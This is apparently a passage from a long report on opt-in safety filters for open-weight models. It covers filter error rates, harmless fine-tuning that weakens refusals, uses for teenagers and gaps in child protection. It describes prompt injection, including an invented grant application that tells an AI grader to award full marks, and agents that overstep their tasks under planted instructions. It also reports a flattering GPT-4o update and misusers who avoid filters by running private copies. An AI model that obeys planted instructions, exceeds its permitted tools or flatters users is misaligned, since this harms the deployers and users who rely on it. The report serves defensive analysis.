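| 0.1% | 69% | 11% | 690 | 310 | 109,890 | 0.6% |

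A false alarm rate of 1% is within the wide range that researchers have found. In *SelfGrader* (2026), a version of Llama Guard used as an input filter had a false alarm rate of 0% on school maths and programming tasks, about 0.4% on everyday instructions, and 5.4% on harmless prompts that look suspicious. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), the rate for Llama Guard 4 was 0.1%. All three papers present rival tools, but that is unlikely to explain the 0.1% figure, because *GuardrailAgent*'s own tool had a higher rate of 1.6%.

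Filters that catch more harm may also block more harmless messages. *Exstill* (2026) tested filters on a thousand harmless prompts chosen because they look especially toxic. gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 90.5% of them, and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 73% and 82%. The comparison may favor the paper's own filters, which flagged 7% and 15%. Few services receive many messages like these, but a chemistry app might, because students have good reasons to ask about poisons, explosions and dangerous mixtures, so its false alarm rate will probably be higher than that of an app for French verbs.

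How the company should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If it blocks every flagged message, one harmless message in a hundred gets a refusal. Most students can rephrase the question, so this may be acceptable in exchange for stopping 900 harmful messages, although a student who has just mixed two cleaning products needs an answer quickly. Some deployers consider such refusals harmful enough that they don't use a filter. But if the company closed an account or reported a student to their school after a single flag, it would be wrong about 92% of the time.

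When the filter is wrong, a warning does less harm than blocking the answer. The company could let the answer through and add a line about ventilation and the number of a poison helpline. This wouldn't stop a student who means harm, and students may learn to ignore a warning that is usually irrelevant.

Human review suits decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. Staff would read about 12 flagged messages for each harmful one, compared with about 1,000 messages without the filter. At a minute per message, reviewing the flagged messages among the million would take roughly 180 hours. Review usually happens after the student has received an answer, so it is better for spotting a student in trouble or correcting the rules than for preventing the first harm. It also means that strangers read students' messages, most of which are harmless.

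A second filter can shorten the queue. François and colleagues suggest using a small, fast filter while the service is running and a larger, slower one for checks that can wait. Suppose the second filter keeps 95% of the harmful messages in the queue and 10% of the harmless ones. Staff then have 1,854 messages to read, of which 855 (46%) are harmful. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two filters are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

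### Why deployers struggle to compare filters

The Columbia Convening found in 2024 that deployers could not look up which filter worked best for a service like their own. Mozilla's summary of the meeting, *A different take on AI safety*, reports that there was no open, standard way to evaluate filters across types of content and languages. Weaknesses could therefore go unnoticed, and deployers had to run time-consuming tests themselves.

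François and colleagues propose a standard template for describing filters. Its fields include the risks and languages a filter covers, whether it checks inputs or outputs, its size and licence, and whether it explains its decisions. This would help a deployer rule out unsuitable filters, such as one that only works in English. But for performance, the template only links to each filter's own documentation, so the deployer still has to compare scores from different tests.

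A single ranking might not solve this, because filters enforce different rules. Meta says it did not compare Llama Guard 4 with competitors because they usually follow other policies. That explanation is convenient for Meta, but Kang's education results show that the difficulty is real. One filter may score lower than another because its makers never meant it to catch cheating.

Mozilla has since released software that makes it easier to test filters. *Introducing any-guardrail* describes a common interface that lets a deployer try several filters without rewriting its app for each. According to Mozilla, one of the biggest complaints about filters is that they don't work in a company's own setting, either because their categories don't fit the company's needs or because real messages differ from the training examples.

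The interface does not provide the labelled messages that a good test needs. The homework company can estimate its false alarm rate fairly easily by running a few thousand ordinary messages through each filter and reading the ones it flags. Measuring the detection rate is harder, because if one message in a thousand is harmful, staff would have to read about 100,000 messages to find 100 harmful ones. A small company will probably have to write its own examples, which may not resemble what students send.

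### Refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning

When a filter misses a harmful message, the model may still refuse it. But fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, as described in the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance. This can happen even if the homework company trains its copy only on harmless worked problems in maths and chemistry.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured this effect in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They removed anything about safety from two widely used sets of general questions and answers, then fine-tuned each model on them. Each set had 14,624 pairs. They repeated every training run five times with different random choices, saving a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the models 440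 unsafe requests, including requests for hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified medical advice, and used another model to judge whether each answer helped with the request.

In every case, the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more unsafe requests than the originals. The size of the increase varied by chance. After four passes through one dataset, Llama complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending only on the random choices made during training. A deployer who tests one fine-tuned copy and then trains another in the same way can't assume the second will behave like the first.

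To find the cause, the researchers also had Llama answer the same questions itself and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This weakened its refusals much less, so most of the damage seems to come from new content or a new style of answer rather than from the process of fine-tuning. That is a problem for deployers, who fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

Later work has found the same problem with material very close to the homework company's. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful examples did. *DataShield* (2026) looked at the models' internal activity after harmless fine-tuning and found that they could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply with the harmful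 ones.

A model that stops refusing unsafe requests after fine-tuning does not always give harmful answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with unsafe requests more often than they gave answers that a filter judged harmful. With the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Fraser and colleagues found something similar when they measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. Mistral's answers became more toxic on average after fine-tuning, while Llama's changed little. The 73% and 82% therefore measure how often the model tried to help, and the real harm would be lower.

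An external filter avoids this problem because it has its own weights, which fine-tuning the main model does not change. Suppose the original model refuses 80% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 40%. Without a filter, 1,000 harmful requests would get 200 harmful answers from the original model and 600 from the fine-tuned one. If a filter catches 90% of the requests, and its misses are unrelated to the model's, those numbers fall to 20 and 60. The company's fine-tuning still triples the number of harmful answers, but 60 is far fewer than the 200 the original model would give without a filter.

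Fine-tuning the model may change the filter's accuracy even though the filter's weights stay the same. If the model picks up an unusual style, its answers may look less like the text the filter was trained on. The company should test the whole system again after each round of fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing the model's own refusals by copying the part of the original weights that produces them back into the fine-tuned model.

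### Harm that a message does not show

These rates cover only harm that a careful reader could find in the text, and some harmful messages look ordinary. If the homework app wrongly tells a student that two cleaning products are safe to mix, the sentence reads like any other chemistry advice. Llama Guard 4 has a category for advice that presents dangerous things as safe, but to apply it here, the filter would have to get the chemistry right where the main model got it wrong. Meta acknowledges a similar limit for defamation, copyright and elections, where a filter may need current facts that it does not have.

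One of Mozilla's asylum questions asked how many days an Iranian in Milan has to appeal after Italy rejects an asylum claim. The chatbots gave inconsistent answers, around 15 days or around 30. FlowJudge could not look up the law, yet it rated such an answer factual and fully compliant. Anyone who relied on the wrong number could miss the deadline. Another danger was advice to contact their home country's embassy, which is sensible for most travellers but could expose a political refugee to arrest.

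Better rules could catch the embassy advice, because the deployer can write down that it is dangerous for these users. Checking the deadline requires a filter that can look up facts. Mozilla's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes a later experiment in which a judge with tools found a factual error that the same kind of judge without tools had missed, and lowered the answer from a pass to borderline. But looking things up takes time, and a student waiting for an answer will notice the delay.

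Harm can also build up over a conversation in which every message is acceptable. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows how this might happen. A filter shouldn't block a message that praises someone's plan to leave their job and borrow money for a business. But an assistant that praises the plan every day for a month and never mentions the risks may do real damage.

Giving the filter more of the conversation helps in some cases. Kang and colleagues found that, of the 14 filters that worked well enough to compare, 12 did better on conversations than on single messages about code, and 13 did better on conversations about cybersecurity, with an average gain of more than five points in F1. But in those conversations the user gradually revealed a harmful purpose, so there was something for the filter to find by the end. A month of excessive encouragement may never contain a moment that reveals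 the harm. The deployer would need a rule about the pattern as a whole and a record of earlier conversations to check against that rule.

Opt-in safeguards are most limited when a model can act. An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks, such as booking travel or moving money, and its effects depend on what the tools do. François and colleagues describe an agent that books a hotel and a taxi exactly as asked, but sends the traveller to a dangerous area late at night. They also describe a banking agent that can view balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payments. Each ability is harmless alone, but together they would allow the agent to replace one transfer of $30,000, which the bank would flag, with three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning.

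A filter that checks one message or transfer at a time will find nothing wrong. François and colleagues therefore call for filters that assess the whole sequence of an agent's actions. Some now exist. *UniGuard* (2026) includes one in its comparisons, AgentDoG, which is designed to detect risks from tool use and multi-step tasks. A deployer can also limit the tools themselves, for example by setting a maximum payment or requiring the user to approve each transfer. These limits work even when the filter is wrong, but they interrupt the user and make the agent less convenient.

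## Does it stop malicious users of an honest service?

A person with bad intentions may use or attack someone else's service instead of running their own copy of a model. A student might use the homework app to bully a classmate, or try to extract other students' records from it. The company's filters do apply to this student, but people can evade filters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that, at least for agents, no defence can stop every attack without also blocking legitimate use.

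A block prevents harm only if the malicious user can't cause the same harm with another copy of the model. For some harms they can't, because only the service has the necessary users, data or power to act.

### Harms that need this particular service

Suppose the homework app has study groups where students can post messages, and the model can help draft them. A student who wants to humiliate a classmate in front of the group can write the insult by hand, or with another model, and paste it in. A filter on the answers from the app's model would miss it, so the company has to check the posts themselves, regardless of who or what wrote them.

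No other copy of the model can reach the student records. Besides filtering requests for someone else's grades, the company can let the model read only the records of the student who has logged in. No wording of a request can then produce another student's records.

Someone who has never used the service can attack it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. According to *INFUSE* (2026), which tests such attacks on agents, researchers showed in 2023 that planted instructions could lead to data theft from deployed systems. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions about the attacker, who controls some of the text that the agent reads (such as a web page or an email), knows which defences are in place, and can adapt the attack to them. The attacker is assumed not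 to control the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. It is realistic to assume that attackers know how opt-in safeguards work, since anyone can download and study them.

For example, a foundation might use a model to score grant applications, and an applicant might add a sentence telling any AI that reads the application to give it full marks. The foundation's software sends the model the scoring instructions and the application as a single text. The model cannot reliably distinguish the foundation's instructions from the applicant's, so it may follow the applicant's.

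The foundation can first run each application through a filter that looks for passages addressed to the model. *INFUSE* mentions LlamaFirewall, an open-source package of several such filters for AI agents. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) suggests converting every application to a standard form before the model reads it, and adding to each evaluation a score for signs of attempted manipulation. Staff could then read the suspicious applications themselves.

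When the filter catches the planted sentence, this applicant can't get around it by using an unguarded copy of the model. That copy might give the application full marks, but its score wouldn't affect whom the foundation funds.

Protection against prompt injection is still weak, and François and colleagues listed it among the significant gaps in open safety work. Where a deployer puts the protection also matters. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six cooperating agents whose standing instructions told them to reject unauthorised requests. Across 14 kinds of attack, four of the six still went beyond their permitted tasks at least once, because they couldn't reliably tell planted instructions from genuine messages.

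The paper then proposes protections that work outside the text the model reads. One cut the success rate of instructions planted in outside material from 43% to 9.5%. Another gives each agent only the tools its job requires, so an agent that looks up documents can't run code, even if a planted instruction tells it to. These results cover the paper's own defences on one system, and 9.5% still gives a persistent attacker a good chance. But they suggest that a deployer who relies on standing instructions alone is poorly protected.

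### Harms that another copy could do instead

If the filter blocks a fraudster's request for the homework app to write 10,000 scam emails, the fraudster can get them from an unguarded copy of the model, so the people who receive the emails are no better off. The company still has good reasons to block the request, since it doesn't want to pay for the computing or have its name linked to fraud.

A formula for one service can take this into account:

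share of harm prevented = detection rate × (1 − displacement rate)

The displacement rate here is the share of blocked attempts that people complete elsewhere. Suppose fraudsters make 100 attempts and the filter catches 90. If they complete 80% of the blocked attempts with an unguarded copy of the model, 72 of the 90 still cause harm, and the filter has prevented 18. For planted instructions in grant applications, the displacement rate is close to zero, so a filter that caught 90 of 100 attempts would prevent about 90.

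These numbers are invented. The real displacement rate is hard to measure because a host can see that someone stopped sending requests, but not whether they gave up or went elsewhere. Hugging Face switched to open-weight models after closed models blocked its investigation, which shows that a skilled organisation will change models when a safeguard gets in its way. But we can't infer much from this about how many ordinary fraudsters would do the same.

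### What it takes to run a private copy

The largest open-weight models are too big for ordinary computers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights the Chinese company published in July 2026. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, specifies at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, or sixteen of the older H200s. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more processors for efficient service.

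Other models need much less. The table adds figures from Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*, Cybernews' *I ran a 120 billion parameter AI model on a budget GPU*, and Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*.

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
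| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | about 1.7 TB | 8 GB300 or 16 H200 data-centre processors |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion | about 1 TB | four Mac Studio desktop computers, roughly $38,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | about 61 GiB for the weights | one 80 GB data-centre processor, or a gaming PC with 64 GB of ordinary memory |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | about 17 GB for the weights | one high-end gaming graphics card |

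Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, less than three months after the Kimi K3 weights came out. By Meta's own benchmarks, it beats Kimi K3 at visual reasoning and agentic tasks, yet it fits on a few desktop computers. Their price would still put off most individuals.

A person can also rent the hardware. Google Cloud publishes instructions for running Kimi K3 on its machines, and GMI Cloud advertises H200 processors at $2.60 an hour each. Sixteen would cost about $42 an hour, or $1,000 a day. That would deter someone who is just curious, but not a criminal group that expects to earn more than it spends. The cloud company can close a customer's account, but the customer's messages to the model don't have to pass through a filter run by the company.

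Third-party companies often host open-weight models for people who lack the hardware to run them. Digital Trends notes, for instance, that Muse Spark Open is available through Groq and OpenRouter. Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?*, an opinion piece, argues that most consumers won't experience Kimi K3's full abilities because they lack the computing power. This is true of running the model at home, but a misuser who can't afford to do that may look for a host with weaker filters, which one careful deployer can't prevent.

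The fraudster doesn't need a model of this size. The writer at Cybernews ran gpt-oss-120b on a gaming PC at 15 to 20 tokens a second (a token is a piece of text, often a little shorter than a word). The model can run this fast because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so most of them can stay in ordinary memory. At that rate, the PC would take about two days to write 10,000 scam emails of 300 tokens each, or three million tokens in total.

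Lack of skill stops some people, depending on the task. The vLLM guide rates its Kimi K3 setup as "hard", though it supplies the commands to copy. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced that two more programs supported the model on the day its weights were released. The Cybernews writer, working at home without a guide, turned off a desktop app's checks against loading a model too large for the computer, then used the app with its default settings.

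Tom's Hardware had more trouble with Qwen 3.8 27B. On one of the fastest gaming cards, a common program took roughly half an hour to start answering a very long prompt. A fraudster writing short emails would not have this problem, but someone using an agent to search large amounts of stolen material might. The need for skill therefore limits displacement more for complicated misuse than for simple misuse.

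Someone who gets a private copy running may still have a worse model than a host offers. Using data up to August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models of any size lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

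This lag only delays misuse. If a kind of misuse requires today's best model, someone with a gaming graphics card may be able to do it at home in a year or so, provided the pattern holds. Misuse that last year's models could already help with, such as writing scam emails, is possible at home now.

Malicious users of the homework company's service may lose no quality by leaving it, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the same model without the filter. If the company has chosen a small model to save money, a gaming graphics card may be enough, and the filter then does the least to stop misuse from moving elsewhere.

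### What a host can do besides filtering

A filter checks the text it receives. A host also knows which account sent the text, can keep a log of that account's past activity, and can suspend the account.

Suppose the homework app's filter catches 90% of harmful requests, and a user keeps rewording the same one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the company suspends the account at the third flag, the user has to succeed within three attempts, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure, so both figures are probably too low. But suspension also helps by giving them fewer failures to learn from.

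The rule would also catch honest users. With a false alarm rate of 1%, about 8% of students who each send 100 harmless messages would collect three flags by chance, so staff should read the log before they suspend anyone. Three unrelated questions about poisons may come from a student revising for an exam, but the same refused request in three wordings is more suspicious.

A suspended user may open a new account. The company can make this harder by requiring a school login or a payment card, but that reduces other users' privacy. Suspension also doesn't stop an attacker who has no account, such as someone who plants instructions in a web page. The foundation can deal with attackers more easily because it knows who submitted each grant application and can reject the application.

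A host can also use logs to improve its safeguards and warn others. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding misuse that could support biological weapons development. According to CBS News, it also used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because it oversees the system that runs its model, Claude.

The homework company can do the same in its own app, but it can't see what users do after they leave. Its log may end with a refused request. If the user then starts a private copy, there is no account to suspend, and any record is on the user's own computer. If the company sees signs in the log that someone may be in danger, it should consider reporting them as well as closing the account, since a suspended user may continue where no host can see.

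## Which harms to minors can it prevent?

An opt-in safeguard can prevent some of the harm teenagers would otherwise encounter in homework apps and companion apps, where people chat with an AI character as they would with a friend. This requires that the company behind the app wants to protect them. Most teenagers who use these apps are not trying to get around the filters. An opt-in safeguard cannot stop an adult from running an image model on a private computer to make sexual images of children.

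In a 2025 survey, 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion and over half did so regularly (cited in Egal and Taskin, 2026, *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*).

### OpenAI's teen safety policies

In March 2026, OpenAI released six policies for apps that teenagers use (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. OpenAI wrote each policy as a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight filter, which classifies text according to whatever rules the deployer supplies. Other reasoning models can use the same prompts. A deployer can check messages as they arrive or review stored ones later.

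OpenAI released the policies to help deployers write the rules that a filter needs. It argues that even experienced teams struggle to turn a general aim, such as protecting teenagers, into precise instructions, because this takes knowledge of both adolescence and AI. The policies don't fill every gap in a filter's standard list. Their six areas leave out cheating, as do Llama Guard 4's categories, so the homework company would have to write that rule itself.

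Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the consultancy everyone.ai advised on the policies. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point, does not present them as a guarantee of teen safety, and says they leave out some of its internal rules. According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, the company's own products also take extra care with teenagers over self-harm and suicide, and over requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. None of the six policies is specifically about either subject.

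The announcement gives no detection or false alarm rates for the policies. A deployer therefore has to measure how well the filter applies them.

### From a message to a response

The message and labels in this example are invented, but the steps follow OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, the instructions that come with the policies.

A 15-year-old on a school swimming team is using the homework app to study the energy in food. She asks how little she could eat each day and still race on Saturday. She may be curious about the chemistry or developing an eating disorder.

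The company's server sends the student's message to gpt-oss-safeguard with the policy the company has chosen, which covers harmful body ideals and behaviours. Suppose the policy has three labels: "allowed" for facts about nutrition, "sensitive" for questions about restricting one's own food, and "prohibited" for content that encourages extreme dieting. The filter compares the message with the policy's definitions and examples and returns "sensitive", because the student is asking about restricting her own food and the message doesn't encourage extreme dieting.

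The company then has to decide what to do with that label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves deployers to decide "how, if at all" they use the filter's conclusions. Here, the company's software lets the main model answer but adds an instruction to explain how the body uses energy, give no personal minimum, and suggest talking to a coach, parent or doctor. The server checks the draft answer against the same policy. If the model has given a minimum anyway, the student sees a prepared reply instead. The software also saves the exchange for staff to review.

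Blocking the question would be simpler, but the student would learn nothing and might look for a number elsewhere. *SaplingGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for adolescents, cites research that found people's reactions to refusal, explanation, redirection and partial help varied with context.

The company may want to reword the policy, for instance to allow more detailed answers about sports nutrition. A change that corrects one verdict can make others wrong, so OpenAI supplies test examples for each policy and advises deployers to run them before using a new version.

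How well a filter protects minors depends on what the deployer does when it flags a message. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to court filings reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*, the system flagged hundreds of messages for self-harm content but never ended a session or alerted anyone. OpenAI hosted that model and controlled all of its safeguards, so open weights played no part in the failure. But a deployer who installs a filter on an open-weight model and ignores its flags could repeat it.

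### Tests on young people's conversations

Filters that do well on general tests may miss much of what worries researchers about teenagers and AI. For *YouthSafe* (2025), Yu, Liu and colleagues asked 15 Americans aged 13 to 21 to share their conversations with ChatGPT, Character.ai and similar services. The researchers divided 344 conversations into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled 918 of them, or 23%, as risky. Some kinds of risk were rare or missing, so they used language models to generate another 8,450 exchanges.

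The researchers kept 2,921 exchanges for testing, of which 63% were risky, and ran five existing filters on them. Three of the filters could also take the researchers' own rules about risks to young people. The detection rates in the table below come from the paper, and the false alarm rates are calculated from its figures for detection and precision.

| Filter | Detection rate, filter's own rules | Detection rate, youth rules | False alarm rate, filter's own rules | False alarm rate, youth rules |
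|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | not tested | 1% | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 8% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 23% | not tested | 17% | not tested |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 35% | 44% | 6% | 10% |
| Aegis (NVIDIA) | 45% | 66% | 12% | 23% |

The youth rules raised Aegis's detection rate by about half, which supports OpenAI's view that good written policies matter. But the rules also nearly doubled its false alarms. Llama Guard 3's results barely changed, so better rules help only if the filter can apply them. The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, the filter OpenAI wrote its policies for.

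Yu and colleagues also trained their own filter, which caught 89% of the risky exchanges but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the safe ones. If one message in a hundred in the homework app were risky, only about 4% of this filter's flags would be right, far too few to justify suspending an account. They trained it on the rest of the collection they tested it on, so it may do worse on conversations from elsewhere.

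The low scores partly reflect the researchers' broad definition of risk. One category is relationship advice from an AI, which some companies would reasonably allow. But a company that relied on Llama Guard 3 alone would miss nearly everything the researchers consider risky. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, cites what appears to be this test when it warns that having a safeguard doesn't mean young people are protected.

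The main model matters as well as the filter. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 500 prompts covering twelve areas of risk to children. In four areas, the prompts imitate a child who, for example, depends emotionally on an AI or uses it in place of a therapist. In the other eight, they imitate someone who wants to exploit a child, such as by impersonating a trusted adult. A panel of 30 parents and a clinical psychologist judged sample answers, and the researchers used their judgements to calibrate three language models that graded the rest.

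The share of unacceptable answers ranged from 2% for the best model to 58% for the worst. When a second parent re-rated 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time, so small differences between models may mean little. Rater disagreement can't explain the gap between the best and worst models, though. As a rough illustration, if a filter caught 66% of the worst model's unacceptable answers, about 20% of its answers would still be unacceptable, compared with 2% for the best model with no filter. The benchmark does not penalise needless refusals, so a model could score well and still be unhelpful to teenagers with ordinary questions.

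*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on invented scenarios involving Chinese adolescents, some with one message and some with several. Even the leading models gave some answers that received negative scores. The paper also cautions that a good score does not show that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised.

### Which users are minors?

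A deployer can't use OpenAI's policies to determine a user's age. If nearly all the homework app's users are school students, the company can apply the policies to everyone. The choice is harder for a company whose companion app has both teenage and adult users. Applying the policies to everyone denies adults romantic roleplay that may be legal for them, but if the company applies them only to users it believes are minors, it misses teenagers who pass as adults.

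In its own products, OpenAI applies teen protections to users who say at sign-up that they are under 18, and lets parents apply them through parental controls. It has also introduced age-prediction software, which estimates whether a user is a minor. None of this comes with a downloaded model, so a deployer has to build or buy its own.

If a company protects only the minors it recognises, a simple formula gives the result:

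share of minors' risky messages caught = share of minors recognised × detection rate

The formula assumes that recognised and unrecognised minors send risky messages equally often. Suppose a companion app recognises 60% of its minors and its filter catches 66% of the risky messages those minors send. The app then catches about 40% of all risky messages from minors. A filter that catches 89% would raise this to 53%. Recognising 90% of the minors and keeping the old filter would raise it to 59%.

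To recognise more minors, a company usually has to collect more information, such as a school login, an identity document or an analysis of how someone writes. *SaplingGuard* goes further by using a profile of the adolescent, on the grounds that some risks depend on who is asking. A profile might help a filter judge the swimmer's question, but the company would hold a sensitive record about her that someone could steal or misuse.

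One set of rules for everyone under 18 would also be crude. OpenAI wrote its policies for teenagers, while *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tests whether models give suitable answers to children aged 7 to 11. A company with younger users can't assume that the teen policies are strict enough, or that an answer written for a 16-year-old will make sense to an eight-year-old.

### Over-reliance on a companion

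A companion app may tell a lonely teenager every evening that it is always there to listen. No single message breaks any of the six policies, but over several months the teenager may come to depend on the companion and spend less time with friends.

Partly in response to OpenAI's project, everyone.ai wrote a separate policy on model behaviour, focused on exclusivity and over-reliance. OpenAI's announcement does not define exclusivity, but the term seems to mean a companion presenting itself as a replacement for other people. In the announcement, everyone.ai's chief scientist, Mathilde Cerioli, describes content policies as an important first step towards work on how a model's behaviour can shape risks over time.

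A filter could catch some of this harm in a single reply, such as one telling a teenager that nobody else understands them. In Yu's test, existing filters missed between 57% and 100% of the exchanges involving developmental, social or learning harm, while the researchers' own filter missed 17%. So existing filters miss some of this harm because nobody has trained them to find it.

Other signs of over-reliance do not appear in the text. The company can see from its logs that a teenager has started using the app for five hours a day, or at three in the morning, but a filter that receives one exchange at a time cannot detect either pattern.

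OpenAI recommends combining its policies with product design decisions, user controls, transparency that teenagers can understand, monitoring, and age-appropriate responses. It leaves the details to the deployer. For example, a companion app might stop sending messages that draw users back after they have said goodnight, or let a teenager and a parent agree on a daily limit. Staff could also look for changes in use over several weeks. These measures are better suited to over-reliance than a content filter is because they deal with how much and how often someone uses the app.

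The Next Web suggests that protecting minors may require monitoring systems that are entirely outside the model. Opt-in filters already run outside the model, but addressing over-reliance also requires someone to act on what the logs show. All of these measures are optional, like the filter, and a teenager who dislikes them can switch to a companion app that has none.

### When a child mentions abuse

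A child may also reveal harm that has nothing to do with the app. Egal and Taskin describe a girl who asks for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Research on child protection has found that children often disclose abuse indirectly, in the middle of another conversation. If the chatbot only explains volcanoes, its answer contains nothing harmful, but it fails to respond to a sign that the child is in danger.

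Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories from 17 filters, benchmarks and usage policies to see whether existing safety systems would detect a child's disclosure of abuse. Thirty were too vague to classify. Of the rest, 104 concern the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. None covers a child who reveals that another person is hurting them. Child abuse appears often, but as something a model must not describe or encourage.

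They then sent five invented messages to six consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek. None of the 30 responses asked the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend after a partial disclosure. The chatbots did best when a child reported that a named friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. All six recognised the harm and refused to help hide it. The test was small, and the two researchers initially disagreed on the scores for six responses. It also used finished products, so it doesn't show what a deployer could achieve with a filter and a policy written for this purpose.

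The homework company could write such a policy, but it would have to choose the response carefully. Children often complain that a parent shouted at them, so a sensitive rule would flag thousands of ordinary remarks. Telling a parent could alert the person responsible for the abuse. Egal and Taskin add that the flags from every filter they examined are meant to trigger a block or refusal, which would silence the child. gpt-oss-safeguard has an advantage here because the deployer decides what each label does. A flag could lead the app to ask a gentle question and offer the number of a children's helpline. The company would still have to decide when staff should read the conversation and whom they should contact.

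### People who make abuse images in private

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. In the first half of 2026, it assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of such material, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Most showed girls and children aged 7 to 13.

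Those figures cover only still images. Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* reports that the IWF found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a combined total of 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14%. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, it must have found fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024, so the 40% rise may be partly a recovery from a low year.

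The totals also include only what analysts find, so they miss images that someone makes and never shares. Nor do they show how many children are affected. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out that some people make large sets of images of the same child.

Some victims are real children whose likeness someone has used. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes figures from Report Remove, a service that helps children get intimate images of themselves taken off the internet. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports in which children believed that someone had faked or manipulated the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI.

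Casper and colleagues state that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. (A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step.) The claim relies partly on IWF research from 2024, so the mix of tools may have changed since, and the IWF's recent totals aren't broken down by tool. Still, one would expect people who want to avoid supervision to choose these models.

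When Stability AI and its research partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the accompanying software included an optional filter that blanked any finished picture that appeared to be sexual. The filter helped developers of public art apps, because an innocent request could sometimes produce an explicit picture. But people who wanted such pictures could run a private copy without the filter.

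Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, argues that technology companies have a duty to build tools that people cannot abuse in this way. An opt-in filter can't meet that demand. The criminal law applies to the person making the images whether or not they run a filter, but the police have to find that person first. In the UK, it is illegal to make this material, to adapt an AI model for the purpose, or to distribute such a model to others. Developing such a model carries a sentence of up to five years.

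This person and the homework company differ on only one of the three tests: what the person in control wants. Both control their own copy of a model, and the company could remove its filter just as easily, but it keeps the filter because it wants to protect its students. If it stopped wanting the filter, the students would lose that protection. If someone tried to make abuse images through a guarded service instead, a block might only lead them to use another copy. These limits apply regardless of the victims' age or the seriousness of the harm.

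## What if a deployer has reason to leave it out?

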